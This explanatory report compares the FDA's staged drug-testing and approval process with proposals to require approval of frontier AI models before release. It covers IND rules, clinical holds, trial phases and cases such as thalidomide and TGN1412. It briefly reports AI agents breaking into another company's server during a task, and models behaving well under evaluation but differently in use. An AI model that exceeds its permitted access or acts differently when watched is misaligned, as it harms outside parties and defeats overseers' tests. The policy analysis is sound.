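# The FDA's Staged Testing and Approval Process as a Model for Evaluating General-Purpose AI Before Release

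## What the drug-approval model is and why it is proposed for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. It bases this decision on tests that the company must run, first on animals and then on people. Since 2023, scientists, officials and legislators have proposed that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems go through a similar process before the public can use them.

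The drug process runs in a fixed order. The sponsor, meaning the company or person legally responsible for the tests, starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people and includes a protocol, a plan that sets out in advance who will take the drug, at what dose, what the investigators will measure and when they will stop. If the FDA agrees, the first human trials (phase 1) test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and later trials (phases 2 and 3) test safety and benefit in patients. The sponsor reports results to the agency throughout, then submits all the evidence in a marketing application, which the FDA approves or rejects. After approval, the agency can still ask for further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

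### Testing joined to a veto

This arrangement is called approval regulation. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before the firm takes a further step, such as release, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The two components, mandatory testing and a veto, support each other. A sponsor follows the FDA's rules on how to run a trial because it needs the results to win approval. The veto differs from an ordinary licence because the agency bases its decision on evidence it told the sponsor to collect.

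The veto also changes what firms do long before a regulator uses it. Firms test more than they would for their own purposes because regulators usually want more proof, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the system's cost comes from these experiments rather than the agency's decision. They also describe a slower incentive to stay on good terms with reviewers. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company will soon need the same reviewers to approve another drug. AI developers also depend on releasing new models, so this incentive, at least, looks easy to reproduce.

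Other kinds of regulation have one of the two components, or neither:

- Disclosure makes a firm hand over information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on those results.
- An audit brings in someone to check the firm's product or conduct. The auditor may find something alarming, and the product can stay on sale all the same unless some other rule attaches a consequence to the finding.
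- Liability works after the event: people who have suffered harm sue, and the prospect of paying them is supposed to make the firm careful beforehand.

These can coexist with a veto, as they do in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell say that an argument for one is not enough to reject another.

"FDA-like" can also mean several things, because the FDA does not regulate everything the way it regulates drugs. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the three classes into which the FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. For most in the middle class, the maker must send the agency a notification, which it reviews, and most in the highest class need full approval. NTIA thought the notification model could be instructive for AI systems of limited risk,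 but warned that it might slow development. It also admired the FDA's database of reports of harm from products already in use. Somebody who asks for "an FDA for AI" might want any of these, but this report is concerned with proposals to require approval before release.

Carpenter and Ezell recount that a 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale, but gave it no power to block new ones. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress also required sponsors to prove that a drug was effective. Each step followed a crisis and depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics that made the required tests possible. For AI, this history suggests that a regulator can start with weak powers and gain strong ones later, but also that the power to block a release is of limited use until there are tests good enough to base the decision on.

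### Models, tests and kinds of release

The kind of AI model discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developer sets the weights by training, which means running huge quantities of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build their own products on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Carpenter and Ezell add that frontier models tend to be expensive to develop, that the same skills can be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and that some of the risk extends beyond the individual user to whole systems.

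An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations resemble exams, with set tasks and a scoring rule. In others, known as red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to draw out dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, had carried out 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet released.

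AI evaluations have weaknesses that drug trials mostly lack. Red-teamers look for the dangers they can imagine, and Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the financial regulators whose stress tests before 2008 did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Training may also produce a model that behaves well in tests but differently in use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", which has no equivalent in a drug molecule.

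After training a model, a developer can widen access to it in several steps. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that made it, for instance to write the company's own software. In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen outsiders. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic let only a handful of partner companies use Mythos, a model that could find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. General release opens the model to anyone. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which lets it withdraw the model later, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it can't get them back.

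These distinctions matter because a veto has to apply at a particular step, and for AI it is not obvious which one. Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize a drug that failed in development and put it to other uses. An unreleased AI model may be dangerous because thieves can copy its weights, and because it can act on the outside world while its developer is still working with it. Financial Express' *'Same as pharma'* mentions an incident earlier in 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into a server of another company, Hugging Face, while working on a task for the developer OpenAI. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, or for operating the datacentre that hosts it.

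Changes made after release would also complicate an approval process for AI. A company that builds on a released model can retrain it slightly or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter what the model can do. A drug regulator can tell when a molecule is new, but somebody would have to define when a modified AI model counts as a new one.

### Who has asked for it, and in what words

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, proposed the idea to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023 (*Oversight of A.I*, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified beside him. According to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*, Marcus wanted a new federal agency that could review systems before release, monitor them afterwards and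 recall faulty ones. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, he asked for "a safety review like we use [at] the FDA prior to widespread deployment". Carpenter and Ezell quote another version of his proposal, in which the regulator would evaluate large-scale deployment by "balancing risks and benefit".

Three years later, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, made the comparison on Fox Business. He said on 6 May 2026 that the administration was studying an executive order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would go through a process and be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026; Fortune, 2026). Hassett was responding to Mythos and was mostly concerned about damage to the computer networks of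 American businesses and government.

His colleagues did not adopt the phrase. That evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to submit models voluntarily and, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The order does not meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation because it includes neither mandatory tests nor a veto.

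Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, made the most literal version of the proposal on a podcast in early October 2026. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that nobody can simply make a new drug and sell it: "You have to convince the FDA." He estimated that this takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and called such a process "the very least we should have for AI". In a later interview with The Guardian, relayed by Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he said companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. He cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as a warning, and argued that releasing a product and suing the maker afterwards is the wrong way round. This argument against relying on liability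 alone is strongest where the harm is grave and no payment can undo it.

The three men asked for slightly different things. Hassett wanted models "proven safe", which is a stricter test than the FDA applies to drugs. Many approved medicines are poisonous to some degree, and the agency accepts that when the benefit to the patient is large enough. Marcus and Hinton spoke of weighing good against harm, which is closer to what the FDA does but hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A drug's sponsor names a disease and shows what the drug does for people who have it. Nobody has an equivalent list of what a general-purpose model is for, so it is hard to say what a trial of its benefits would measure. In the words quoted here, all three also called for approval before release, which would leave developers free to train models and deploy them internally without it.

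A common reason for wanting the FDA model is distrust of companies that test their own products. In the week of Hassett's remark, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that AI developers test their systems behind closed doors and that a government review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The second objection is an argument for giving the regulator a veto. As for the first, drug companies also run or pay for most of their own trials, but they follow a plan the regulator has seen, under rules it enforces, and cannot sell the drug unless the results persuade it. An AI regime could copy this while leaving the testing with the companies, though outside testers might still be worth having for other reasons.

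### What the veto rests on

Carpenter and Ezell describe several conditions that support the FDA's power to refuse approval. The agency can identify the product and the firm responsible for it. It knows most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are usually big enough to estimate how often they occur. It is also hard to test or market a new medicine unnoticed, because hospitals, insurers and the medical profession are all involved. Writing in 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions yet, but they expressly left open that this could change. They worried most about whether a regulator could enforce rigorous testing and whether anyone had reliable indicators of catastrophic risk.

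The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the sponsor will carry out more studies afterwards, when the agency can no longer withhold approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later sponsors had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments, or 31 per cent, and had submitted another 8 for the agency's review. Some of the rest may only have been late, and the review covers only one year's approvals. Still, the same companies had finished the trials they needed for approval. This gives reason to suspect that an AI scheme with the FDA's tests and paperwork but without its power to refuse approval would get much less from developers than the FDA gets from sponsors.

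This is only a suspicion, because other parts of the drug process may matter as much: the plan fixed in advance, the permission needed before the first risky test, and the evidence that builds up stage by stage. Which of these parts make the process effective, and can an AI version have them?

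## The application to begin human testing

Until the early 1960s, a US drug company could test a new drug on patients without telling the FDA. The government had controlled the sale of new drugs since 1938 but left testing to the companies and the doctors they recruited. Congress extended that control to testing in 1962, after a drug that the FDA had never approved reached thousands of Americans in the name of research. Sponsors now request permission to start human trials by submitting an investigational new drug application (IND).

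### How the law came to cover tests as well as sales

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had safely taken as tablets or powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that the company then sent out 633 shipments. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the number at 105.

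No law required Massengill to test for toxicity or prohibited it from selling a poisonous medicine. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for it and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, so about six gallons had caused all the deaths. According to Ballentine, a few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. Compulsory testing is easiest to justify in a case like this, where chemists already knew how to run an ordinary test that would have shown the product was poisonous.

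Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, says the Act required manufacturers to prove a drug safe before selling it. That is a fair account of the evidence required, but the timetable favoured the manufacturer. An application took effect automatically on the 60th day after filing unless the FDA acted, so a drug could reach the market because a reviewer had fallen behind. The agency could postpone that date only to the 180th day. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an AI approval scheme based mainly on aircraft certification, treats the short review period as one of the Act's main weaknesses.

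Under this arrangement, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor. Each time the 60 days were about to run out, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which started another 60 days. She still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors in West Germany and Australia linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The company withdrew its application the following spring.

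Kelsey had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but the company had given it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "investigational" drug, and they had given it to roughly 20,000 patients. The 1938 Act made an exception for drugs meant solely for investigation by qualified experts, and a company could use the exception without asking the FDA. In practice, the exception had become a way to distribute thalidomide, and very little research resulted. Many of the doctors kept poor records, and many patients did not know the drug was experimental. *Certified Safe* cites a count of 17 abnormal births in the United States.

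The U.S. Congress dealt with both problems in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. For sales, it reversed what happens if the review period ends without a decision. The drug now stays off the market, because nobody may ship a new drug for sale unless an FDA approval is in effect. The agency has 180 days to approve an application or offer the sponsor a hearing, and the two can agree on a longer period. *Certified Safe* summarises this as giving the FDA 180 days to deny a drug, which understates the change by leaving out what happens if the agency misses the deadline. The same law also introduced a requirement to prove effectiveness with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies by qualified experts.

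Congress authorised the FDA to require reports of preclinical work, including animal tests, "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing" before anyone gave a drug to people. The FDA could also require doctors to agree in writing to supervise the patients themselves and not pass the drug on, and it could require sponsors to keep records and report results. Doctors had to promise to tell patients that the drug was experimental and get their consent, but they could skip this when they judged it unfeasible or against the patient's interests.

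### What the sponsor has to file

The current rules are in Part 312 of the federal regulations on food and drugs, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987). Legally, an IND is an exemption. It remains unlawful to ship an unapproved drug, but once an IND is in effect the sponsor may ship it to named investigators, the doctors who conduct the trial. The file contains:

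- A general investigational plan for the coming year. The sponsor explains why it wants to study the drug, which disease it has in mind, what kinds of trial it will run and about how many patients will take part. It also sets out any severe risks that it expects from the animal data or from experience with related drugs.
- A protocol for each planned trial. It says whom the investigators will exclude, how they will choose the dose, how high they will go and how they will watch for harm. In phase 1 an outline will do, except for anything critical to safety, such as blood tests. In phases 2 and 3 the sponsor must describe every aspect of the study and plan in advance for departures it can foresee.
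- An investigator's brochure. The sponsor writes this for the doctors who will give the drug. It summarises what the substance is, what it did in animals and in any people who have taken it, and which side effects to look out for.
- Manufacturing data. The sponsor describes the drug's composition, how and where it is made, the acceptable limits for purity and strength, and evidence that it will stay stable for the length of the trial. The FDA expects this information to grow as the trials do and does not want final specifications at the start.
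- Animal and laboratory data. The sponsor must give the results from which it concluded that the trial was reasonably safe, with full tables of data for each toxicity study meant to support that conclusion. It must also identify the people who reached the conclusion, give their qualifications and say where an inspector can see the records.
- Previous human experience. This includes trials and sales abroad, and any country where the drug has left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness.

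The application contains the sponsor's judgement, the names of the people who made it, and enough raw data for the FDA to reach a different conclusion. The amount of evidence required depends on how novel the drug is, what researchers already know about it, how risky it looks and which phase the sponsor wants to start. For example, a sponsor planning a short trial can submit less stability data than one planning a long trial. An AI version could borrow this sliding scale fairly directly. A developer might have to provide more evidence before testing a model with internet access than before testing it on an isolated computer.

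Other provisions of Part 312 prevent a repeat of the thalidomide distribution. A sponsor may not promote an investigational drug as safe or effective, sell it commercially or "test market" it. It may charge trial participants only with the FDA's written permission, and then only for its direct costs. It also may not drag out a trial once it appears to have enough data to apply for approval. OpenAI called its public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a "research preview". A drug company could not release an unapproved product to the public on that basis.

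The rules also offer one way to decide when a modified product counts as new. According to eCFR, a trial of a drug already on sale can go ahead without an IND if, among other conditions, the dose, route of administration and choice of patients don't significantly increase the risk. The sponsor also must not intend to use the results to support a new use or a significant change to the label. An unchanged drug may therefore need a new IND if a sponsor wants to use it differently.

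A developer can run laboratory and animal studies without an investigational new drug application (IND) and needs the FDA's permission only before testing the drug in people. This makes sense if a drug in a laboratory cannot hurt the public. But AI models have already harmed outsiders during tests, so an AI regulator that waited until the first outside user would step in later than the FDA does, after the public could already have been harmed.

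### The thirty-day wait and the power to stop a trial

Once the FDA receives an IND, the sponsor must wait 30 days. If the agency has not ordered a clinical hold by then, the IND takes effect and the trial can begin. The agency may also say yes sooner. So the default that Congress abolished for sales in 1962 survives for first trials, in a shorter form, and the FDA's silence means different things at different steps:

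| What the sponsor wants to do | If the FDA does not answer |
|---|---|
| Sell a new drug, under the 1938 Act | It could start selling 60 days after filing |
| Sell a new drug, since 1962 | It may not sell |
| Start the first trial under a new IND | It may start after 30 days |
| Start a further trial under an existing IND | It may start once it has submitted the protocol and an ethics board has approved it |
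| Restart a trial after a clinical hold | It may not restart |
| Run emergency research on patients who cannot consent | It may not start |

The difference in risk plausibly explains why a first trial can begin unless the FDA objects, while a drug needs approval before it goes on sale. A first trial usually involves 20 to 80 people under close observation, and the FDA can stop it at any time, so wrongly allowing one does limited damage. A drug on general sale can reach millions before anyone notices a problem. For AI, too, the choice of default would largely determine what happens when the regulator has too few staff. Risky tests would go ahead unreviewed if they could start without a reply from the regulator, but requiring approval would delay harmless ones.

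A clinical hold is an order to delay a trial or suspend one already under way. In a suspended trial the investigators may not give the drug to anyone new, and they should take existing patients off it unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. In phase 1, the FDA may impose a hold if:

- the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators lack the training or experience to run it;
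- the investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete;
- the file contains too little information to assess the risk; or
- in a trial for a life-threatening disease, the sponsor excludes men or women who could have children because of possible harm to their fertility or offspring (with some exceptions).

In phases 2 and 3, but not phase 1, the agency can also stop a trial because its design is clearly too weak to meet its stated aims. eCFR attributes this difference to the agency's objectives, which are to protect participants in every phase and, from phase 2, also to judge whether a trial is likely to produce the evidence needed for approval. An AI regulator would probably want to judge test quality from the beginning, since a badly designed evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe even if nobody is injured during the test.

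Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold. It can then give the order by telephone, but must explain it in writing within 30 days. The sponsor is free to ignore the agency's other comments. After the sponsor submits a complete response and asks the FDA to lift the hold, the agency has 30 days to reply.

Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that the FDA issued hundreds of hold letters every year. Some were partial holds, which stop one trial, or part of one, and let the rest continue. Reviewers intervene more often than that figure shows, because discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients, according to archived FDA guidance. Much of the effect of the power to impose holds, like that of the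 veto over sales, may therefore come before the agency issues any order.

In more serious cases, the FDA can terminate the IND, which ends every trial under it. The grounds include departing substantially from the protocol, leaving required facts out of the file, and failing to report serious reactions. The sponsor usually gets 30 days to respond, but the agency can terminate the IND at once if continuing the trials would put people in immediate and substantial danger.

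### Ethics boards and consent

The FDA shares control over a trial with an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research to protect participants. The sponsor promises in the IND that a board will review each study before it starts and as it continues. The investigator must report unanticipated problems to the board and get its approval before making changes, unless waiting would leave participants exposed to an immediate hazard.

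The ethics board must explicitly approve each trial. When a sponsor adds a trial to an existing IND, however, the FDA only needs to have received the protocol before the trial begins. For many trials, then, the only explicit approval comes from the board.

Investigators must also obtain each participant's informed consent. The present exceptions are narrower than the one Congress wrote in 1962. For emergency research on people who cannot consent, for instance, the sponsor has to file a separate IND and wait for written authorization. Consent transfers poorly to AI, since the people a dangerous model might harm are often not its users, and nobody can ask them all. The independent board might transfer better, because it could at least refuse on behalf of people who were not consulted.

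### Changing the plan and reporting harm

A sponsor may revise a protocol during a trial, but it must tell the FDA first if the change significantly affects participants' safety. In phases 2 and 3, the same rule covers changes that significantly affect the study's scope or scientific quality, such as dropping the control group. Raising the dose beyond the plan always requires advance notice. The change can take effect once the FDA has received it and the ethics board has approved it. If participants are in immediate danger, the investigators can make the change first and notify the agency and the board afterwards.

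Investigators must immediately report every serious adverse event to the sponsor, whether or not they think the drug caused it. "Serious" covers death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity, birth defects, and some events that need treatment to prevent one of these. The sponsor then decides whether it must report the event to the FDA, which it must do if the event is unexpected and there is evidence that the drug caused it. One case of an uncommon injury that drugs are known to cause, such as liver damage, can be enough evidence. If the event is common among the patients being studied even without the drug, the sponsor compares how often it occurs in people who took the drug and people who did not.

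The sponsor must send this report to the FDA and to all investigators using the drug within 15 calendar days of determining that the event qualifies. If an unexpected reaction kills someone or puts them at immediate risk of death, the sponsor has 7 days from when it first receives the information. This makes it harder for the sponsor to delay the report by taking longer to decide whether the event qualifies. Under the eCFR, the 15-day limit also applies to worrying results from other studies, including animal studies, and to a clinically important rise in the rate of a known reaction. A sponsor that decides its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the trials concerned within five working days.

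A reaction is "unexpected" if it is missing from the investigator's brochure, or if it is more severe or more specific than the brochure indicates. For example, if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of a patient's liver tissue is unexpected. The sponsor's earlier prediction thus becomes the standard for judging later events. AI incident reporting would work better with a similar standard, because a developer that hasn't written down what it expects a model to do in a test can easily decide afterwards that a strange result was nothing new.

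### TGN1412: a cleared trial that went wrong

On 13 March 2006, investigators at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave an antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time. The German company TeGenero had developed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. The antibody activated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by attaching to a receptor on them called CD28. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, had authorised the trial, and an ethics committee had approved it. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo.

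TeGenero's starting dose looked cautious. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without apparent harm, and the volunteers received 0.1, 500 times less. The standard method at the time adjusted the monkeys' dose for body size, which gave about 16 milligrams per kilogram for a human, and then divided by ten for safety. That would have allowed a starting dose of 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, 16 times what TeGenero chose.

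The investigators dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart and finished in little more than an hour, about as long as the first symptoms took to appear. The six men who had received the drug developed headaches, fever and falling blood pressure as their T cells released large amounts of signalling proteins. Within a day, all six were critically ill with failing organs. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

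The MHRA found no contamination or dosing error that could explain the reaction. The antibody had activated T cells, as its makers intended, but far more strongly than in monkeys. In 2010 researchers at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control offered an explanation. A type of memory T cell that carries CD28 in humans lacks it in the monkey species TeGenero had used. If those cells caused the reaction, tests in the monkeys could not have revealed the danger at any dose.

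At the end of 2006, an expert group appointed by the British government and led by the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended that sponsors of drugs of this kind stop basing the first human dose only on the highest dose that animals tolerate. Sponsors should also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, using human cells and the strength with which the drug binds to its target, and start from the more cautious figure. The group estimated that the dose in London was enough to occupy roughly 90 per cent of the available CD28 receptors. It also recommended giving the drug to one volunteer first and waiting long enough to see the effects before giving it to others. The European Medicines Agency put both recommendations into a guideline in 2007 and tightened it in 2017, after a volunteer died in another early trial in Rennes, France.

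Review of the protocol could have limited the harm in London. The protocol included the ten-minute dosing interval, and a reviewer could have objected to it without knowing anything about monkey T cells. Waiting a day after the first infusion would probably have spared five of the six men. A reviewer could also have calculated how many receptors the dose would occupy. But reviewers could not have known about a finding that no test had produced. They also can't detect a bad result that a sponsor hides, unless an inspector checks the records.

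Small trials can also miss reactions by chance. If 80 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 27, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 20 people, it could be as high as about 1 in 7. The later phases involve more people partly for this reason. AI evaluators can repeat a test thousands of times at little cost, so they can find rare behaviour more easily if the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model.

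### Less reliance on animals

Cases like TGN1412 have strengthened the argument for relying less on animals. In 2022 Congress amended the law so that a sponsor can support its first human trial with other methods, such as human cells or computer models. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, the class that includes TGN1412. The IND regulations have changed little. The sections described here show no amendments after December 2023 in the eCFR's text of 16 June 2026, and sponsors must still submit adequate information from studies in laboratory animals or in vitro (outside a living body).

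Testing TGN1412 on human cells instead of monkeys might not have prevented the London disaster. When the British researchers mixed the dissolved antibody with human blood cells, the usual way to run such a test, they saw no dangerous response. One appeared only when they fixed the antibody to a surface, and they knew to keep looking because six men had already fallen ill.

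## From first trial to marketing decision

A drug that passes its first human trial usually needs several more years of testing before its sponsor can apply to sell it. A trial with a few dozen volunteers can show roughly what dose people tolerate, but it can take thousands of participants to show that the drug helps patients and rarely causes serious harm.

### Three phases and the meetings between them

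The FDA's regulations divide human testing into three phases and give the usual size of each:

| Phase | What the investigators want to find out | Usual number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises | 20 to 80 |
| 2 | Whether the drug seems to work in patients with the disease, at what dose, and with what common side effects | Up to several hundred |
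| 3 | Whether the benefit is large enough to justify the risks, and what the label should tell doctors | Several hundred to several thousand |

A sponsor needs a range of doses that people can tolerate before starting phase 2, and a dose worth pursuing and some sign of benefit before starting phase 3. Longer human trials also require longer animal studies. Under international guidelines, trials lasting more than six months normally require six-month studies in rodents and nine-month studies in another species.

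Sponsors don't need formal approval to move from one phase to the next. Apart from clinical holds, the FDA influences progress mainly through meetings. The most important comes at the end of phase 2, when the sponsor and the reviewers discuss whether it is safe to proceed to phase 3, how to design it and what else the marketing application will need. The agency records what they agree. Under its regulations, it then presumes that a trial run as agreed is designed well enough to support approval, unless there is a significant scientific development in the meantime. A sponsor can also ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews a planned trial within 45 days and can commit in writing to the design.

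These understandings sometimes break down. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine because its trial had not compared the vaccine with the best one available. Moderna's chief executive said the agency had agreed to the comparison before the trial began. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* reports that the FDA reversed its decision a week later, on the basis that Moderna would run another study in older adults after approval. An AI developer would also want to know in advance which tests would satisfy the regulator, and the regulator would need enough expertise to specify those tests and not change them later.

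Most phase 3 trials randomly assign patients to either the drug or a control group that takes a placebo or an existing treatment. This makes the groups similar on average, so any large difference between them probably comes from the drug. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what. The protocol names the endpoint, the outcome by which the investigators will judge the trial. The FDA prefers endpoints that reflect how patients feel, function or survive, according to its draft guidance for sponsors, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The agency may accept a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count, if there is good evidence that it predicts one of these.

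The sponsor should also choose its main analysis in advance, since it could otherwise try several and report the most flattering result. Even a well-designed trial can produce unreliable results. For example, if side effects reveal who got the drug, the FDA may distrust an improvement in how far patients can walk in six minutes, because knowing what they took can affect how far they walk.

### The marketing application

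The application (an NDA for most drugs, a BLA for vaccines and other biological products) covers manufacturing, animal studies, human trials and the proposed label. It also contains data on individual patients, with full case records for those who died or dropped out because of a side effect. FDA statisticians use the data to rerun the sponsor's analyses and try their own. The agency also considers unfavourable trials, and a well-run trial that found no effect can cast doubt on others that succeeded.

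Inspectors visit factories and selected trial sites, where they compare the sponsor's data with patients' original records. In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek that enrolled about 24,000 people, they found that the doctor who had recruited the most participants had fabricated data, and she later went to prison. But in January 2003 the FDA presented the trial to a committee of outside experts without mentioning the problem, and the committee recommended approval. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004 based on other evidence and later restricted its use, partly because it could damage the liver.

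Advisory committees like this one usually meet and vote in public, but the FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. In November 2020, no member of one committee accepted the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm worked. The FDA approved it the next June based on a surrogate endpoint, the reduction of a protein in the brain. Biogen, the maker, gave up the drug in 2024.

### Deadlines, fees and decisions

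The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug would be a significant improvement for a serious condition.

In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made sponsors pay for review, and in return the FDA committed to these targets. Until then, many applications had waited because the FDA had too few reviewers. In fiscal year 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Congress must renew the law every five years, and Akin expects it to take up the next renewal in the coming months (*FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development*, 2026).

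The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Reviewers might go easy on companies that pay their salaries, though a sponsor pays the fee whether or not it wins approval. There is better evidence of a problem with deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI*, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, but FDA staff disputed the data.

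The agency has tried still shorter reviews. Under Marty Makary, its commissioner from April 2025 to May 2026, it offered decisions within a month on drugs that served "national interests", according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the programme.

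If the FDA does not approve a drug, it sends a complete response letter listing what is wrong. The sponsor can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. The FDA long kept these letters secret, and even the existence of an application can be confidential. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*, a former FDA chief of staff told an industry meeting that companies' inaccurate descriptions of the letters in press releases drove the agency's staff "crazy". The FDA began publishing the letters in bulk in July 2025. It paused publication in April 2026 after a drug company objected that the letters exposed confidential information, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*.

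After approval, the sponsor must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and since 2007 the FDA has had the power to order safety studies and label changes. For serious diseases, it can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, usually on condition that the sponsor confirms the benefit later. Withdrawing a drug can be slow when the later trial doesn't confirm the benefit. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the sponsor contested withdrawal and the drug remained approved until April 2023.

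### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

Pfizer and the German company BioNTech went from their first human injection to emergency authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine in less than eight months. They ran all three phases in the United States under one protocol. In phase 1, they gave 195 volunteers a placebo or one of two candidate vaccines at various doses. The two candidates produced similar antibody levels, but one caused milder reactions, especially in older people, so the companies chose it. On 27 July 2020, less than three months after the first American injection, they started a combined phase 2 and 3. The first 360 participants formed the phase 2 group and also counted towards phase 3.

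The companies published the protocol that September, before anyone knew the results. The main endpoint was confirmed COVID-19 with symptoms, starting at least seven days after the second dose. The final analysis would take place after 164 cases, with interim analyses at 32, 62, 92 and 120. Testing a useless product five times as data come in, using the usual 5 per cent threshold each time, carries about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false success. The protocol therefore set a higher bar for the interim analyses. The probability that the vaccine prevented at least 30 per cent of cases had to exceed 99.5 per cent at an interim analysis and 98.6 per cent at the final one.

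Participants and the company staff running the trial did not know who had received the vaccine, but an independent data monitoring committee could see this and recommend stopping the trial if the vaccine was doing harm. This arrangement protected the volunteers and kept early results from influencing how the companies ran the trial.

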